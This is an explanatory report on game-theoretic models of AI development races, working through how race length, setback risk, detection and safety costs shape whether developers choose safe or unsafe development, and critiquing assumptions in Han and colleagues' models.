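# How the number of development stages in an AI race affects safety choices and outcomes

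## What a multi-stage race is and how it is modelled

An AI development race is a competition in which companies or countries each try to be first to build an advanced form of AI, and in which safety work slows down whoever does it. Researchers study such races with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of language models playing such a race, describes the standard form, in which players choose each round whether to take safety precautions and advance slowly or skip them and advance fast. These models are deliberately simple and leave out much of what a real company does.

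Models of an AI race differ in how many stages of development they include. In the one-stage model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016, a single contest decides the outcome. A multi-stage model divides the work into steps, and developers earn money from intermediate products. Extra steps spread the final prize over more work, so this income matters more relative to the prize. They also give rivals time to respond to one another. Whether extra steps favour speed or safety depends on details that differ between models. Much of the later work builds on *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020).

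### Two developers, six steps

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a small race in which a safe developer completes one step per round and an unsafe developer completes 1.5. The ratio of the unsafe speed to the safe speed is the speed advantage, s. Two safe developers earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe developers earn 2 each. When one is safe and the other unsafe, the safe one earns 0.6 and the unsafe one 2.4.

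These figures result when the market pays a step benefit, b, of 4 per round, the two developers split it in proportion to their speed, and a safe developer pays a safety cost, c, of 1. *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, an early sketch of the multi-stage race by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, had already used the same rule.

At the end of the race, the developer who is ahead wins a prize, B, of 100, or the two split it if they tie. A developer who is unsafe throughout loses everything it has gained with probability p_r, the setback probability. A developer who is unsafe half the time runs half that risk.

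The experiment ends at a random moment, so the arithmetic is simpler if we assume that the race ends as soon as one developer completes six steps. Two safe developers then need six rounds, and each earns 6 in income and 50 in prize money, or 9.3 per round. Two unsafe developers need four rounds, and each earns 8 in income and 50 in prize money, or 14.5 per round. An unsafe developer facing a safe one also finishes in four rounds, but wins the whole prize and averages 27.4 per round, while the safe one averages 0.6. These figures leave out the risk of a setback, which would lower the unsafe developers' averages.

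Two assumptions in this calculation, both from the Han models, matter more than they seem to. First, payoffs are averages per round, so finishing early is worth something in itself. Second, if an unsafe winner suffers a setback, the prize is lost rather than passed to the slower, safer rival. A model in which the rival received the prize would favour safety more.

### What "length" refers to

The "length" of a race can mean the number of steps at the start, the number remaining, or calendar time. The models mostly concern the number at the start, called the race length, W. This is the number of steps a safe developer needs to reach the final prize, which is six in the example. An unsafe developer covers the same distance in W/s rounds.

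Han and colleagues classify a race as short or long by comparing the prize per step, B/W, with the step benefit, b, rather than by the number of steps, W, alone. A race is short when B/W is far larger than b and long when it is far smaller. With a prize of 10,000 and a step benefit of 4, their race of 100 steps is short because the prize comes to 100 per step. The same race with a million steps would be long because the prize would come to only 0.01 per step.

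The number of steps remaining shrinks as the race proceeds and differs between leader and follower. The strategies that Han and colleagues allow do not depend on this number or on who is ahead. An always-safe developer and an always-unsafe developer do the same thing in every round, and a conditionally safe developer starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move. The study's results about race length therefore concern the total number of steps from start to finish, not whether developers would behave differently near the end.

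Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022), writing for general readers, urged regulators to establish how long different AI races are likely to last, "from sprints to marathons". That advice follows from the model only if each step takes a roughly constant amount of time. If better tools halved the time per step, the race would last half as many years, but the number of steps, W, would stay the same. The income per step, b, could well fall, because a market that pays by the year would pay half as much per step. The race would then be shorter in the sense of B/W against b, because of lower income per step rather than fewer steps.

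### Known and random endings

In the six-step race everyone can see the finish and count down to it. Han and colleagues use this kind of ending in their 2019 preprint, where W is a plain number of required steps. Many models of repeated games use a random ending instead. After each round the game continues with probability ω and stops with probability 1 − ω. The chance of reaching the second round is ω, of reaching the third ω², and so on, so the expected number of rounds is

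1 + ω + ω² + … = 1/(1 − ω).

This sum is the race length W when the ending is random. A continuation chance ω of 0.9 gives an average of 10 rounds, and 0.99 gives 100. Individual races vary widely in length. With ω = 0.9, about 41% end within five rounds and about 12% last more than twenty.

When the last step is known, players get closer to the finish each round and can reason backwards from it. If the race instead has a constant chance of continuing, the expected number of remaining rounds stays the same however many have been played. There is also no finishing line, so the winner is whoever is ahead when the game stops. Fernández Domingos and Han combine the two endings in a race that lasts at least five rounds and, from the fifth on, stops after each round with probability 0.2, for an average of nine rounds.

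### Nash equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own. It need not be a good outcome for anyone. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) uses a version in which a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a cooperator facing a defector gets 1. A player gets one more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

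A race is not always a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round of the example, unsafe development is the better choice whatever the rival does. But two unsafe developers earn 2 each and two safe ones only 1 each, so the round is not a prisoner's dilemma, as Fernández Domingos and Han point out about their own game. The dilemma comes from the risk of a setback. The table gives the payoffs per round for the whole six-step race at three setback probabilities.

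| Own choice and rival's choice | p_r = 60% | p_r = 70% | p_r = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Safe against unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe against safe | 11.0 | 8.2 | 5.5 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 5.8 | 4.4 | 2.9 |

At 60%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Being unsafe is the better choice against either a safe or an unsafe rival, but two unsafe developers get 5.8 each, when both would get 9.3 by being safe. At 70%, the best reply to a safe rival is to be safe (9.3 versus 8.2), while the best reply to an unsafe rival is still to be unsafe (4.4 versus 0.6). The race then has two equilibria, one with both developers safe and one with both unsafe, a pattern game theorists call a stag hunt. The same holds at 80%. The Nash equilibrium concept gives no reason to expect one equilibrium over the other.

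### Imitation instead of calculation

Evolutionary game theory offers a way to choose between them. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) traces it to the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price in the 1970s. The theory assumes a population whose members follow simple strategies, and in which successful strategies spread. They spread by reproduction in biology, and by imitation when the theory is applied to companies. Classical game theory instead assumes players who reason perfectly and know that their opponents do too.

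The process runs as follows. Each member of a finite population (100 developers in the main calculations of Han and colleagues) has a strategy and earns the average payoff from races against the others. At each time step one member compares its payoff with that of another, chosen at random, and may copy the other's strategy. The usual rule for copying is the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula in statistical physics. If the other member earns Δ more, the probability of copying is

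1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)).

When two developers have equal payoffs, the probability that one copies the other is one half. The intensity of selection, β, measures how much payoffs affect copying. At β = 0, the probability is one half whatever the payoffs. At β = 0.1, a rival who earns 10 more is copied 73% of the time. When β is very large, developers always copy a rival who earns more and never copy one who earns less. For moderate values, developers sometimes copy a strategy that does worse than their own, and these mistakes let a population move from one equilibrium to the other.

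If one safe developer appears among 99 unsafe ones, copying will eventually make the population uniform again, with the safe strategy either dying out or spreading to everyone. The probability that it spreads to everyone is called the fixation probability. If both strategies had equal payoffs, this probability would be 1 in 100 by chance alone. A higher value means that selection favours the safe strategy.

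Developers occasionally introduce a new strategy instead of copying an existing one. If this happens rarely, all developers use the same strategy nearly all the time, and the population occasionally switches from one such uniform state to another. The long-run share of time spent in each state is called the stationary distribution. When a paper on AI races reports that unsafe development "dominates" for some set of parameters, the claim is usually based on this distribution. The distribution doesn't show how long one strategy takes to replace another, and Traulsen and Hauert note that in some games this time grows exponentially with population size.

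Members of the model's population race in pairs, over and over, rather than all at once, and learn from how others have fared. This is a fair description of an industry with many separate races for many products. It applies poorly to a single contest for a prize that can be won only once, because by the time there is a winner to imitate, the race is over. One can still read the results as showing which habits competition rewards, but that is a weaker claim than a forecast.

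### Risk dominance

There is a shortcut for finding which of two strategies takes over more easily. Write π(X, Y) for the payoff of a player using X against a player using Y. Strategy X is risk-dominant over Y if

π(X, X) + π(X, Y) > π(Y, X) + π(Y, Y).

In other words, X earns more than Y against an opponent equally likely to use either. In the table, the payoffs from safe development add up to 9.3 + 0.6 = 9.9 at every setback probability. Those from unsafe development add up to 8.2 + 4.4 = 12.6 at a setback probability of 70% and to 5.5 + 2.9 = 8.4 at 80%. So unsafe development is risk-dominant at 70% and safe development at 80%, although both cases have the same two equilibria and everyone is better off in the safe one.

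The reason is that safety has a higher payoff than its alternative only when enough of the population is safe. At 70%, about 77% of the population must be safe, but at 80% only 37% must be. A strategy is risk-dominant if less than half the population must use it for it to have the higher payoff. Traulsen and Hauert show that under the Fermi rule, in a large population, the risk-dominant strategy also has the higher fixation probability, whatever the intensity of selection. *Fixation in large populations* (2014) uses the comparison of fixation probabilities as the definition of risk dominance. With 100 developers and β = 0.1, an unsafe newcomer at 70% is several hundred thousand times as likely to take over a safe population as a safe newcomer is to take over an unsafe one. At 80%, the safe newcomer is more than a thousand times as likely to take over as the unsafe one.

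Risk dominance only compares strategies, so a risk-dominant strategy can still spread poorly. Traulsen and Hauert explain that, under weak selection, a lone newcomer does better than chance only if its strategy pays off when less than a third of the population uses it. Safe development at 80% does not meet this condition, but it prevails in the long run because unsafe newcomers find it even harder to spread.

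In the six-step race, a safe strategy becomes risk-dominant over always-unsafe when the setback probability exceeds about 76%, the risk-dominance threshold. Developers earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe once the probability exceeds about 36%, the collective threshold. The range between the two thresholds is a dilemma zone, where unsafe development spreads even though developers would all earn more if everyone were safe.

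In writing on AI races, "dominance threshold" can mean either a probability or how far ahead a developer must be to dominate its rivals. This report calls the probability the "risk-dominance threshold" and the distance a "decisive lead", which is a lead so large that the follower can no longer win or no longer tries. Neither can be calculated from the other. For example, the six-step race has a risk-dominance threshold of 76%, but it can't be used to find how large a lead would make a follower give up, because its developers never react to their position.

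## The short race: when the final prize outweighs each step

In the six-step race, the prize comes to about 17 per step, roughly four times the step benefit. Han and colleagues study a more extreme case, a 100-step race with a prize of 10,000, or 100 per step. The step benefit, safety cost and speed advantage are again 4, 1 and 1.5. Because the prize is so much larger than the step benefits, a developer's earnings depend almost entirely on whether it wins the prize, how soon, and whether it then loses the prize to a setback.

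### Payoffs in one round

The six-step race left out one feature of the model, the possibility of detection. In each round, unsafe work comes to light with probability p_fo, the detection probability. Customers then avoid the product, and the developer earns nothing in that round. The payoffs per round become:

| Own choice | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | −c + b/2 | −c + (1 − p_fo)b/(s + 1) + p_fo·b |
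| Unsafe | (1 − p_fo)sb/(s + 1) | (1 − p_fo²)b/2 |

The market split and the safety cost work as before, but a safe developer now gets the whole market in rounds when its rival's unsafe work is detected, and an unsafe developer gets its larger share, sb/(s + 1), only when its own work is not detected. If both are unsafe, each earns nothing when its own work is detected, half the market when neither's is, and the whole market when only its rival's is. On average, each then earns (1 − p_fo²)b/2.

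With a detection probability of 10%, two safe developers earn 1 each, and two unsafe developers earn 1.98 each. When one is safe and the other unsafe, the safe one earns 0.84 and the unsafe one 2.16. Unsafe development is still the better choice in any single round.

### Payoffs over the whole race

An unsafe developer finishes in W/s rounds, which is about 67 in this example. If it beats a safe rival, it wins the whole prize, which works out to sB/W, or 150, per round. Two unsafe developers finish together after 67 rounds and get 75 each per round. Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds and get 50 each per round. The unsafe winner therefore gets three times as much prize money per round as a safe developer with a safe rival. Not sharing the prize doubles the amount, and finishing sooner multiplies it by another 1.5.

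To write down the payoffs for the whole race, let u_SS, u_SU, u_US and u_UU stand for the four payoffs in the table above, with the developer's own choice first. The average payoffs per round are then:

| Own strategy | Against always-safe | Against always-unsafe | Against conditionally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-safe | B/2W + u_SS | u_SU | B/2W + u_SS |
| Always-unsafe | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + u_US) | (1 − p_r)(sB/2W + u_UU) | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + v_US) |
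| Conditionally safe | B/2W + u_SS | v_SU | B/2W + u_SS |

The factor 1 − p_r is the chance that an always-unsafe developer avoids a setback. The terms v_US and v_SU are average incomes when an always-unsafe developer meets a conditionally safe one. Their choices differ in the first round only, and both are unsafe for the remaining W/s − 1 rounds, so

v_US = (s/W)[u_US + (W/s − 1)u_UU], and v_SU = (s/W)[u_SU + (W/s − 1)u_UU].

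At a setback probability of 60%, the payoffs are as follows.

| Own strategy | Against always-safe | Against always-unsafe | Against conditionally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-safe | 51 | 0.84 | 51 |
| Always-unsafe | 60.9 | 30.8 | 60.8 |
| Conditionally safe | 51 | 1.96 | 51 |

With only the two unconditional strategies, the short race is a prisoner's dilemma, as the six-step race was at the same setback probability. The developers end up with 30.8 each when they could have had 51 each.

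### Where the two thresholds come from

Developers earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe when

B/2W + u_SS > (1 − p_r)(sB/2W + u_UU).

In a short race B/W is so much larger than b that the income terms, u_SS and u_UU, make almost no difference. Without them, B/2W cancels from both sides and leaves 1 > (1 − p_r)s, or

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones. The collective threshold is the setback probability at which the risk exactly offsets that gain in speed.

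The risk-dominance threshold comes from adding up each strategy's payoffs against both kinds of rival. An always-safe developer gets B/2W in prize money against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An always-unsafe developer gets sB/W against a safe rival and sB/2W against an unsafe one, which makes 3sB/2W, before the risk of a setback. Always-safe is therefore risk-dominant when 1 > 3s(1 − p_r), or

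p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 is the number of half-prizes an unsafe developer wins in total, two against a safe rival and one against an unsafe rival. A safe developer wins only one in total. The condition is the same for a conditionally safe developer because, like a safe developer, it wins no prize money against an unsafe rival.

For a speed advantage of 1.5, the formulas give a collective threshold of 33% and a risk-dominance threshold of 78%. Keeping the income terms gives about 34% and 77% for the 100-step race, so the approximation is good. Neither formula includes the number of steps, so race length affects these thresholds only by changing whether the prize outweighs income. Cutting the race from 100 steps to 10, with the same prize, would move each threshold by less than half a percentage point.

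Detection has little effect for a similar reason. It can only take away the income from a round, which is tiny compared with the prize. In the 100-step race, the risk-dominance threshold is 77.5% with no detection and 76% if all unsafe work is detected in every round. Han and colleagues also consider a harsher rule, under which a developer loses its income in later rounds as well, and find that results for the short race stay the same. This reasoning doesn't apply to a penalty that takes away part of the prize.

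The speed advantage does affect both thresholds.

| Speed advantage, s | Collective threshold | Risk-dominance threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 78% |
| 2 | 50% | 83% |
| 3 | 67% | 89% |

Han and colleagues conclude that controlling the speed of development appears essential in a short race, but their formulas suggest that partly reducing the speed advantage would have a limited effect. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1.1 lowers the risk-dominance threshold by only eight percentage points. The threshold stays above 67% as long as unsafe developers are at all faster, because a developer who is 1% faster still wins the whole prize. Safe and unsafe developers would tie only if the speed advantage disappeared completely, and then even a small risk of a setback would be enough to favour safety.

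### Three zones

The thresholds divide short races into three groups, which Han and colleagues call the compliance zone, the dilemma zone and the innovation zone. Later work on the model, including *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), starts from the same division.

In the compliance zone, which lies above the risk-dominance threshold, developers earn more if all of them are safe, and safe strategies also prevail through imitation. For a speed advantage of 1.5, this zone covers setback probabilities above 78%, and the dilemma zone runs from 33% to 78%. Below 33% is the innovation zone, where unsafe development spreads and developers as a group also earn more from it.

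The dilemma zone contains two kinds of game. If a developer is certain its rival will be safe, it expects prize money of B/2W from being safe too and (1 − p_r)sB/W from being unsafe. It therefore prefers to be safe when p_r exceeds 1 − 1/(2s), which is 67% for a speed advantage of 1.5. Below 67%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and a developer prefers to be unsafe even when it is sure its rival will be safe. Between 67% and 78%, the race is a stag hunt in which unsafe development is risk-dominant, like the six-step race at 70%.

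Han and colleagues simulate one race from the dilemma zone and one from the compliance zone. Both have 100 steps, 100 developers and an intensity of selection of 0.1. The detection probability is 50% rather than 10%, which makes little difference for the reason given above. When the setback probability is 60%, they find that always-unsafe development dominates, and its long-run share works out at almost 100%. A single unsafe developer in an otherwise safe population has about a 64% chance of taking over, while a single safe developer in an otherwise unsafe population has almost no chance.

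At 90%, the two safe strategies each have a long-run share of about half, and unsafe development has practically none. The safe strategies split evenly because a population with only always-safe and conditionally safe developers never sees an unsafe move, so both types behave identically and neither has an advantage. But a lone safe developer in an unsafe population has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over, compared with 1 in 100 by luck alone. An industry that started out unsafe could therefore remain so for a long time, even in the compliance zone.

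Han and colleagues find the same pattern of zones with selection intensities from 0.001 to 0.1, and also when they leave out the conditionally safe strategy. The thresholds for the short race stay the same even if one developer's setback also makes the other lose some or all of its payoff, since a safe developer that has lost to an unsafe one has almost nothing left to lose. Adding more developers widens the dilemma zone.

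### Why conditional safety does not help

Conditional safety does worse here than similar strategies do in many repeated games, where players who start by cooperating and then copy their rival's last move can sustain cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, for example, a player who always defects against such a rival gets 4 in the first round and 2 in every later round, while a player who always cooperates gets 3 each time. From the third round on, the defector has the lower total, and the gap grows with each round.

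Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) note in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that the short race is different, and that adding the conditional strategy does not lead to more safety. The payoffs in the 100-step race show why. In the first round, the unsafe developer completes 1.5 steps and its conditionally safe rival completes one. The rival then switches to unsafe development, and both complete 1.5 steps per round from then on, so the rival stays half a step behind. When the unsafe developer finishes, the conditionally safe one has completed 99.5 steps and gets none of the prize. An always-safe developer would also get none of it, having completed only 67 steps.

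Retaliation lowers the unsafe developer's income from 2.16 to 1.98 per round. After we allow for the risk of a setback, its average payoff of 60.9 falls by only 0.07, because it has in effect won the prize in the first round, before its rival could respond. Conditional safety raises the payoff of the developer that practises it from 0.84 to 1.96, but this is far too little to affect which strategy spreads. In the 100-step race, the risk-dominance threshold is 76.9% for conditionally safe development and 77.4% for always-safe development.

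Retaliation fails because the follower can never make up a half-step lead, and that lead decides who gets the whole prize. If developers who finished within one round of each other shared the prize instead, the conditionally safe developer would get half, because it finishes only a third of a round behind. Conditionally safe development would then be risk-dominant over always-unsafe development at a setback probability of about 34%, the same as the collective threshold.

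The model leaves out developers who start unsafe and then copy their rival, a strategy that Fernández Domingos and Han say earlier AI-race models often omit. Against an always-safe rival, such a developer would be unsafe for one round, keep the half-step lead and win the whole prize at almost no risk. It would average about 100 per round even at a setback probability of 90%, twice what a safe developer gets. The compliance zone may therefore be less secure than the three-strategy model suggests.

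### When regulation improves welfare

Han and colleagues conclude that regulating a short race improves welfare only in the dilemma zone. If a regulator could make every developer act safely at no cost, the average payoff would rise from 30.8 to 51 at a setback probability of 60%. At 90%, regulation would make no difference in the long run, because developers would already be safe. At 10%, it would reduce the average payoff from 69.3 to 51, because nearly all unsafe developers escape a setback and all of them finish sooner. The researchers see a role for encouragement in the two outer zones while developers are still trying out strategies and are slow to imitate the successful ones. In the innovation zone, developers would be encouraged to take risks.

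"Welfare" here means the developers' average payoff, which excludes harm to customers or anyone else an unsafe system might affect. This exclusion matters most in the innovation zone, where unsafe development can give higher welfare even if each developer has a 30% chance of losing everything. At that probability, developers average 53.9 if all are unsafe and 51 if all are safe. The ranking would reverse if each setback also did damage to outsiders worth more than about 6% of the prize. At a setback probability of 10%, the damage would have to exceed about 1.2 times the prize. A regulator responsible for the public would therefore draw the boundary of the innovation zone at a lower setback probability than Han and colleagues do. How much lower depends on the harm to outsiders, which the model does not estimate.

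The boundary also depends on averaging payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers split the same prize as two safe ones, and their only advantage is receiving it after 67 rounds instead of 100. If we compare total payoffs instead, developers in the 100-step race do better when all are safe once the setback probability exceeds about 1%. The innovation zone then almost disappears, and the dilemma zone runs from about 1% to 66%. Averaging per round makes sense if developers can start another equally valuable race as soon as the first one ends, but less sense if the prize can be won only once.

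Even within the model, a short race is not enough to justify regulation. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts simplified this point in their article for general readers, *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, published in The Conversation. They report that developers who always overlooked safety always won the quick races, and they suggest that the races due to end soonest will be "the most important to regulate". That advice fits the example in which the probability of a setback is 60%. With the same prize and the same 100 steps, there is no reason to regulate in the model when that probability is 90%, and there is a reason not to when it is 10%.

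A regulator would therefore need to know roughly how likely a setback is and how much time developers save by skipping safety work. Han and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty by citing the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is widely adopted. But with a speed advantage of 1.5, the dilemma zone covers 44 percentage points of setback probability, so a regulator who knew only that this probability was between 40% and 70% would still know that the model supports intervention.

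## The long race: when income along the way outweighs the prize

If the 100-step race took a million steps instead, the prize would add so little per step that almost everything a developer earned would come from the products it sells along the way. With the same detection probability of 10% and setback probability of 60%, the payoffs per round are:

| Own strategy | Against always-safe | Against always-unsafe | Against conditionally safe |
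|---|---|---|---|
| Always-safe | 1.005 | 0.84 | 1.005 |
| Always-unsafe | 0.87 | 0.795 | 0.798 |
| Conditionally safe | 1.005 | 1.98 | 1.005 |

An unsafe developer that meets an always-safe one still wins the whole prize, but the prize adds only 0.015 per round. Its market income of 2.16 is more than twice what a safe developer would earn in its place, but a 60% chance of losing everything reduces its expected payoff to 0.87. Against an unsafe rival, a safe developer gets 0.84 and an unsafe one gets 0.795. Safe development is therefore the better of the two unconditional strategies against either type of rival, so the long race does not have the prisoner's dilemma found in the short race.

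A conditionally safe developer earns 1.98 against an always-unsafe one, by far the largest payoff. There is reason to doubt this figure, and much of what Han and colleagues report about long races depends on it.

### How the thresholds change

Without the prize terms, the condition for developers to earn more when all are safe becomes u_SS > (1 − p_r)u_UU, or

p_r > 1 − (b − 2c)/[b(1 − p_fo²)].

In a short race, two unsafe developers gain by collecting the prize sooner. In a long race, the prize is very small and market income is the same 4 per round however fast they work, so they gain only because neither pays for safety. Han and colleagues describe unsafe behaviour in a long race as speedy innovation, but in their equations the developers as a group gain from saving money, not from speed.

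With no detection, the threshold simplifies to 2c/b, which is the safety cost as a share of the market income of a developer with an equal rival. In the example, safety costs half of that income, so it is worthwhile when the probability of losing everything to a setback is above 50%. If the safety cost were 0.2 instead of 1, the threshold would be 10%. If safety cost more than the whole income, it would not be worthwhile at any setback probability.

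Always-safe development is risk-dominant over always-unsafe development in a long race when

p_r > 1 − (u_SS + u_SU)/(u_US + u_UU).

Putting the prize back in, the equations of Han and colleagues give these thresholds for races of three lengths, all with a detection probability of 10%:

| Race length, W | Collective threshold | Risk-dominance threshold for always-safe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 77% |
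| 10,000 | 45% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 49% | 56% |

For the two unconditional strategies, the dilemma zone between the two thresholds shrinks from more than 40 percentage points to about six as the race gets longer.

The safety cost now has a large effect. Halving it lowers the collective threshold in a very long race from 49% to 24% and the risk-dominance threshold from 56% to 31%. Speed does not affect the collective threshold, but raising the speed advantage from 1.1 to 3 raises the risk-dominance threshold for always-safe development from 45% to 72%, because a faster developer still takes a larger share of the market in every round. Han and colleagues' claim that speed does not affect the zones in a long race is therefore true of the collective threshold but not of this one.

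### Where one regime gives way to the other

The prize per step equals the step benefit in a race of 2,500 steps, but the results don't change abruptly at that length. At a setback probability of 60%, always-safe development becomes risk-dominant only when the race has about 21,700 steps, where the prize per step is about a ninth of the step benefit. At 65%, about 7,400 steps are enough. Both thresholds grow almost in proportion to the prize.

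The number of steps in a race can change whether always-safe or always-unsafe development is risk-dominant over the other only if the setback probability is between about 56% and 78%. Always-unsafe development is risk-dominant below that range and always-safe development above it, however long the race is.

The developers' common interest also changes with the length of the race, but in the opposite direction. At a setback probability of 40%, developers in the 100-step race earn an average of 51 if all are safe and 46 if all are unsafe. Once the race has more than about 2,700 steps, they earn more if all are unsafe. Ignoring the risk of a setback, two unsafe developers earn about 1.5 times as much per round as two safe ones in a short race, and nearly twice as much in a long one, where safe developers spend half their income on safety. With a lower safety cost, lengthening the race would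 not reverse the ranking.

Han and colleagues simulate short and long races with the same intensity of selection, 0.1, which complicates comparison because payoffs differ by tens in the short race and by tenths in the long one. A developer copies a rival who earns 30 more about 95% of the time, but copies one who earns 0.2 more only 50.5% of the time, barely above chance. Imitation therefore favors the higher-earning strategy much less strongly in the long race. At a setback probability of 60%, a population with only the two unconditional strategies spends about 71% of its time in the safe state, but would spend more than 99.9% there if the intensity of selection were 1. A mixed result in a simulated long race can thus come from small payoffs, even when one strategy has a clear advantage.

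### When safety spreads although risk pays better

The half-step lead that decided the short race is worth almost nothing in a long one, and a conditionally safe developer that switches to unsafe development after the first round recovers its share of the market for the rest of the race. Han and colleagues find that conditionally safe development is then risk-dominant over always-unsafe development when

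p_r > 1/2 − (b − 2c)/[2b(1 − p_fo²)].

This is half the collective threshold, or about 25% in the example. Between 25% and 49%, conditional safety spreads more easily, although developers would earn more if all of them were unsafe. This reverses the dilemma of the short race, because developers now avoid risks that would leave them better off as a group. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should encourage risk-taking in this range. According to their equations, the reversal begins at about 9,300 steps, which is consistent with their statement that risk-taking should be promoted beyond 10,000.

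In a simulated million-step race with a 40% setback probability and a 10% detection probability, the population spends 70% of its time in the conditionally safe state, 17% in the always-safe state and 13% in the always-unsafe state. Developers earn an average of 1.005 per round in either safe state and 1.19 in the unsafe one. The population therefore spends 87% of its time in states where developers earn about 16% less than in the unsafe state.

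More detection lowers all the thresholds, but not equally. In a very long race the equations give:

| Detection probability | Collective threshold | Risk-dominance threshold, always-safe | Risk-dominance threshold, conditionally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 64% | 25% |
| 10% | 49% | 56% | 25% |
| 30% | 45% | 34% | 23% |
| 50% | 33% | 0% | 17% |

The threshold for always-safe development falls fastest because detection reduces an unsafe developer's income far more when its rival is safe. At a detection probability of 30%, an unsafe developer facing a safe rival loses 30% of its income, which goes to the rival. Two unsafe developers lose only 9% of theirs, because the income disappears only in rounds when both are caught. Detection can therefore make unsafe work a bad choice for each developer while barely reducing the income of unsafe developers as a group.

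Han and colleagues find the reversal in two areas. When the setback probability is moderate and the detection probability is low, conditional safety produces it. When the setback probability is low and the detection probability is moderate, always-safe development is enough to produce it. They find that less monitoring would raise developers' average payoff in both areas, while moderate monitoring gives the highest payoff where the setback probability is high. A very high detection probability removes the reversal, because unsafe development then gives a lower payoff for the group as well. In a long race, the harsher rule, under which a developer also loses its income in later rounds, has about the same effect as detection in every round.

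### A missing risk

The conditionally safe developer's payoff of 1.98 against an always-unsafe rival is hard to reconcile with the rest of the model. In a million-step race between them, the conditionally safe developer is safe in the first round and unsafe in the remaining 667,000 or so. The always-unsafe developer behaves almost identically but expects only 0.798, because the payoff matrix multiplies its earnings by 1 − p_r and doesn't do the same for the conditionally safe developer. Yet Han and colleagues say that the risk of a setback grows in proportion to how often a developer is unsafe, so the conditionally safe developer should carry almost the full risk.

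In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, only a participant who wins or ties can suffer a setback. This rule would remove the inconsistency, because a conditionally safe developer finishes half a step behind an always-unsafe one and so would avoid the setback. Han and colleagues do not state this rule in the earlier study, where they describe a setback as something that may happen to unsafe developers during the race. The rule is reasonable in an experiment where most of the money is in the final prize. In a long race, however, a developer that stayed slightly behind could skip safety work for hundreds of thousands of rounds with no risk of a setback, and being second would pay more than twice as much as being first.

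If the conditionally safe developer carries its own risk, the long-race results change considerably:

| Result | Equations as they stand | With the conditionally safe developer's own risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-dominance threshold in a very long race | 25% | 49% |
| Length at which conditional safety becomes risk-dominant at p_r = 60% | About 2,900 steps | About 19,200 steps |
| Long-run shares in the simulated race at p_r = 40% (conditionally safe, always-safe, always-unsafe) | 70%, 17%, 13% | 20%, 7%, 73% |

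The corrected threshold equals the collective threshold, so conditional safety no longer spreads where unsafe development would give developers a higher payoff. In the simulated race, unsafe development now prevails and also has the highest payoff at that setback probability, so the reversal disappears. In the 100-step race, the correction raises the threshold by less than one percentage point.

The area with a low setback probability and moderate detection remains, because always-safe developers never do unsafe work and so the missing factor does not affect them. With the other parameters unchanged, always-safe development can still produce the reversal when the detection probability is between about 18% and 71%. For example, with a detection probability of 30% and a setback probability of 40%, the corrected model still spends about three-quarters of its time in the two safe states, although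 developers would earn about 9% more if all were unsafe. Even if the model's assumptions hold, the advice to encourage risk-taking therefore applies to fewer long races than Han and colleagues report. In those races, a regulator could get the same result by monitoring less.

The missing factor also doesn't change the finding that the ordinary dilemma zone narrows as races get longer, since this narrowing appears with the two unconditional strategies alone. Some later work uses only these two strategies, so its payoffs are unaffected. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), which places developers on networks, sets out payoffs for always-safe and always-unsafe developers, as does the main model in Han and colleagues' 2021 study of incentives.

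### Harm to others

The claim that developers can be too safe depends on counting only what developers earn. At a setback probability of 40% and a detection probability of 10%, each developer earns 0.19 more per round if all are unsafe. This advantage is small enough that if each setback also did damage to outsiders worth more than about 24% of what the developer lost, developers and outsiders combined would be better off with safe development.

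The model also leaves out benefits to outsiders, which would have the opposite effect. The market pays 4 per round whether developers complete one step or 1.5, so customers gain nothing from getting better products sooner. If they did gain, unsafe development could be worth more to society than developers earn from it. A regulator would need to estimate both effects before deciding that an industry was too cautious.

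Setbacks that also hurt the rival made no difference to the thresholds of the short race, but they matter in a long one. In the version that Han and colleagues test, a safe rival loses a fraction γ of its payoff when an unsafe developer has a setback, and with γ at 1 it loses everything. In the long race, conditionally safe development becomes risk-dominant when

p_r > (u_UU − u_SS)/[(2 − γ)u_UU].

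At a detection probability of 10%, this threshold rises from 25% to 33% when γ is one half, and to 49% when γ is 1. Shared risk makes unsafe development spread more widely because it lowers the payoff of a developer that starts safe and meets an unsafe rival, but gives the rival no additional reason for caution. The collective threshold does not change, so the reversal shrinks and, for conditional safety, disappears. Han and colleagues consider this a welfare improvement, since developers more often do what gives them the highest payoff as a group.

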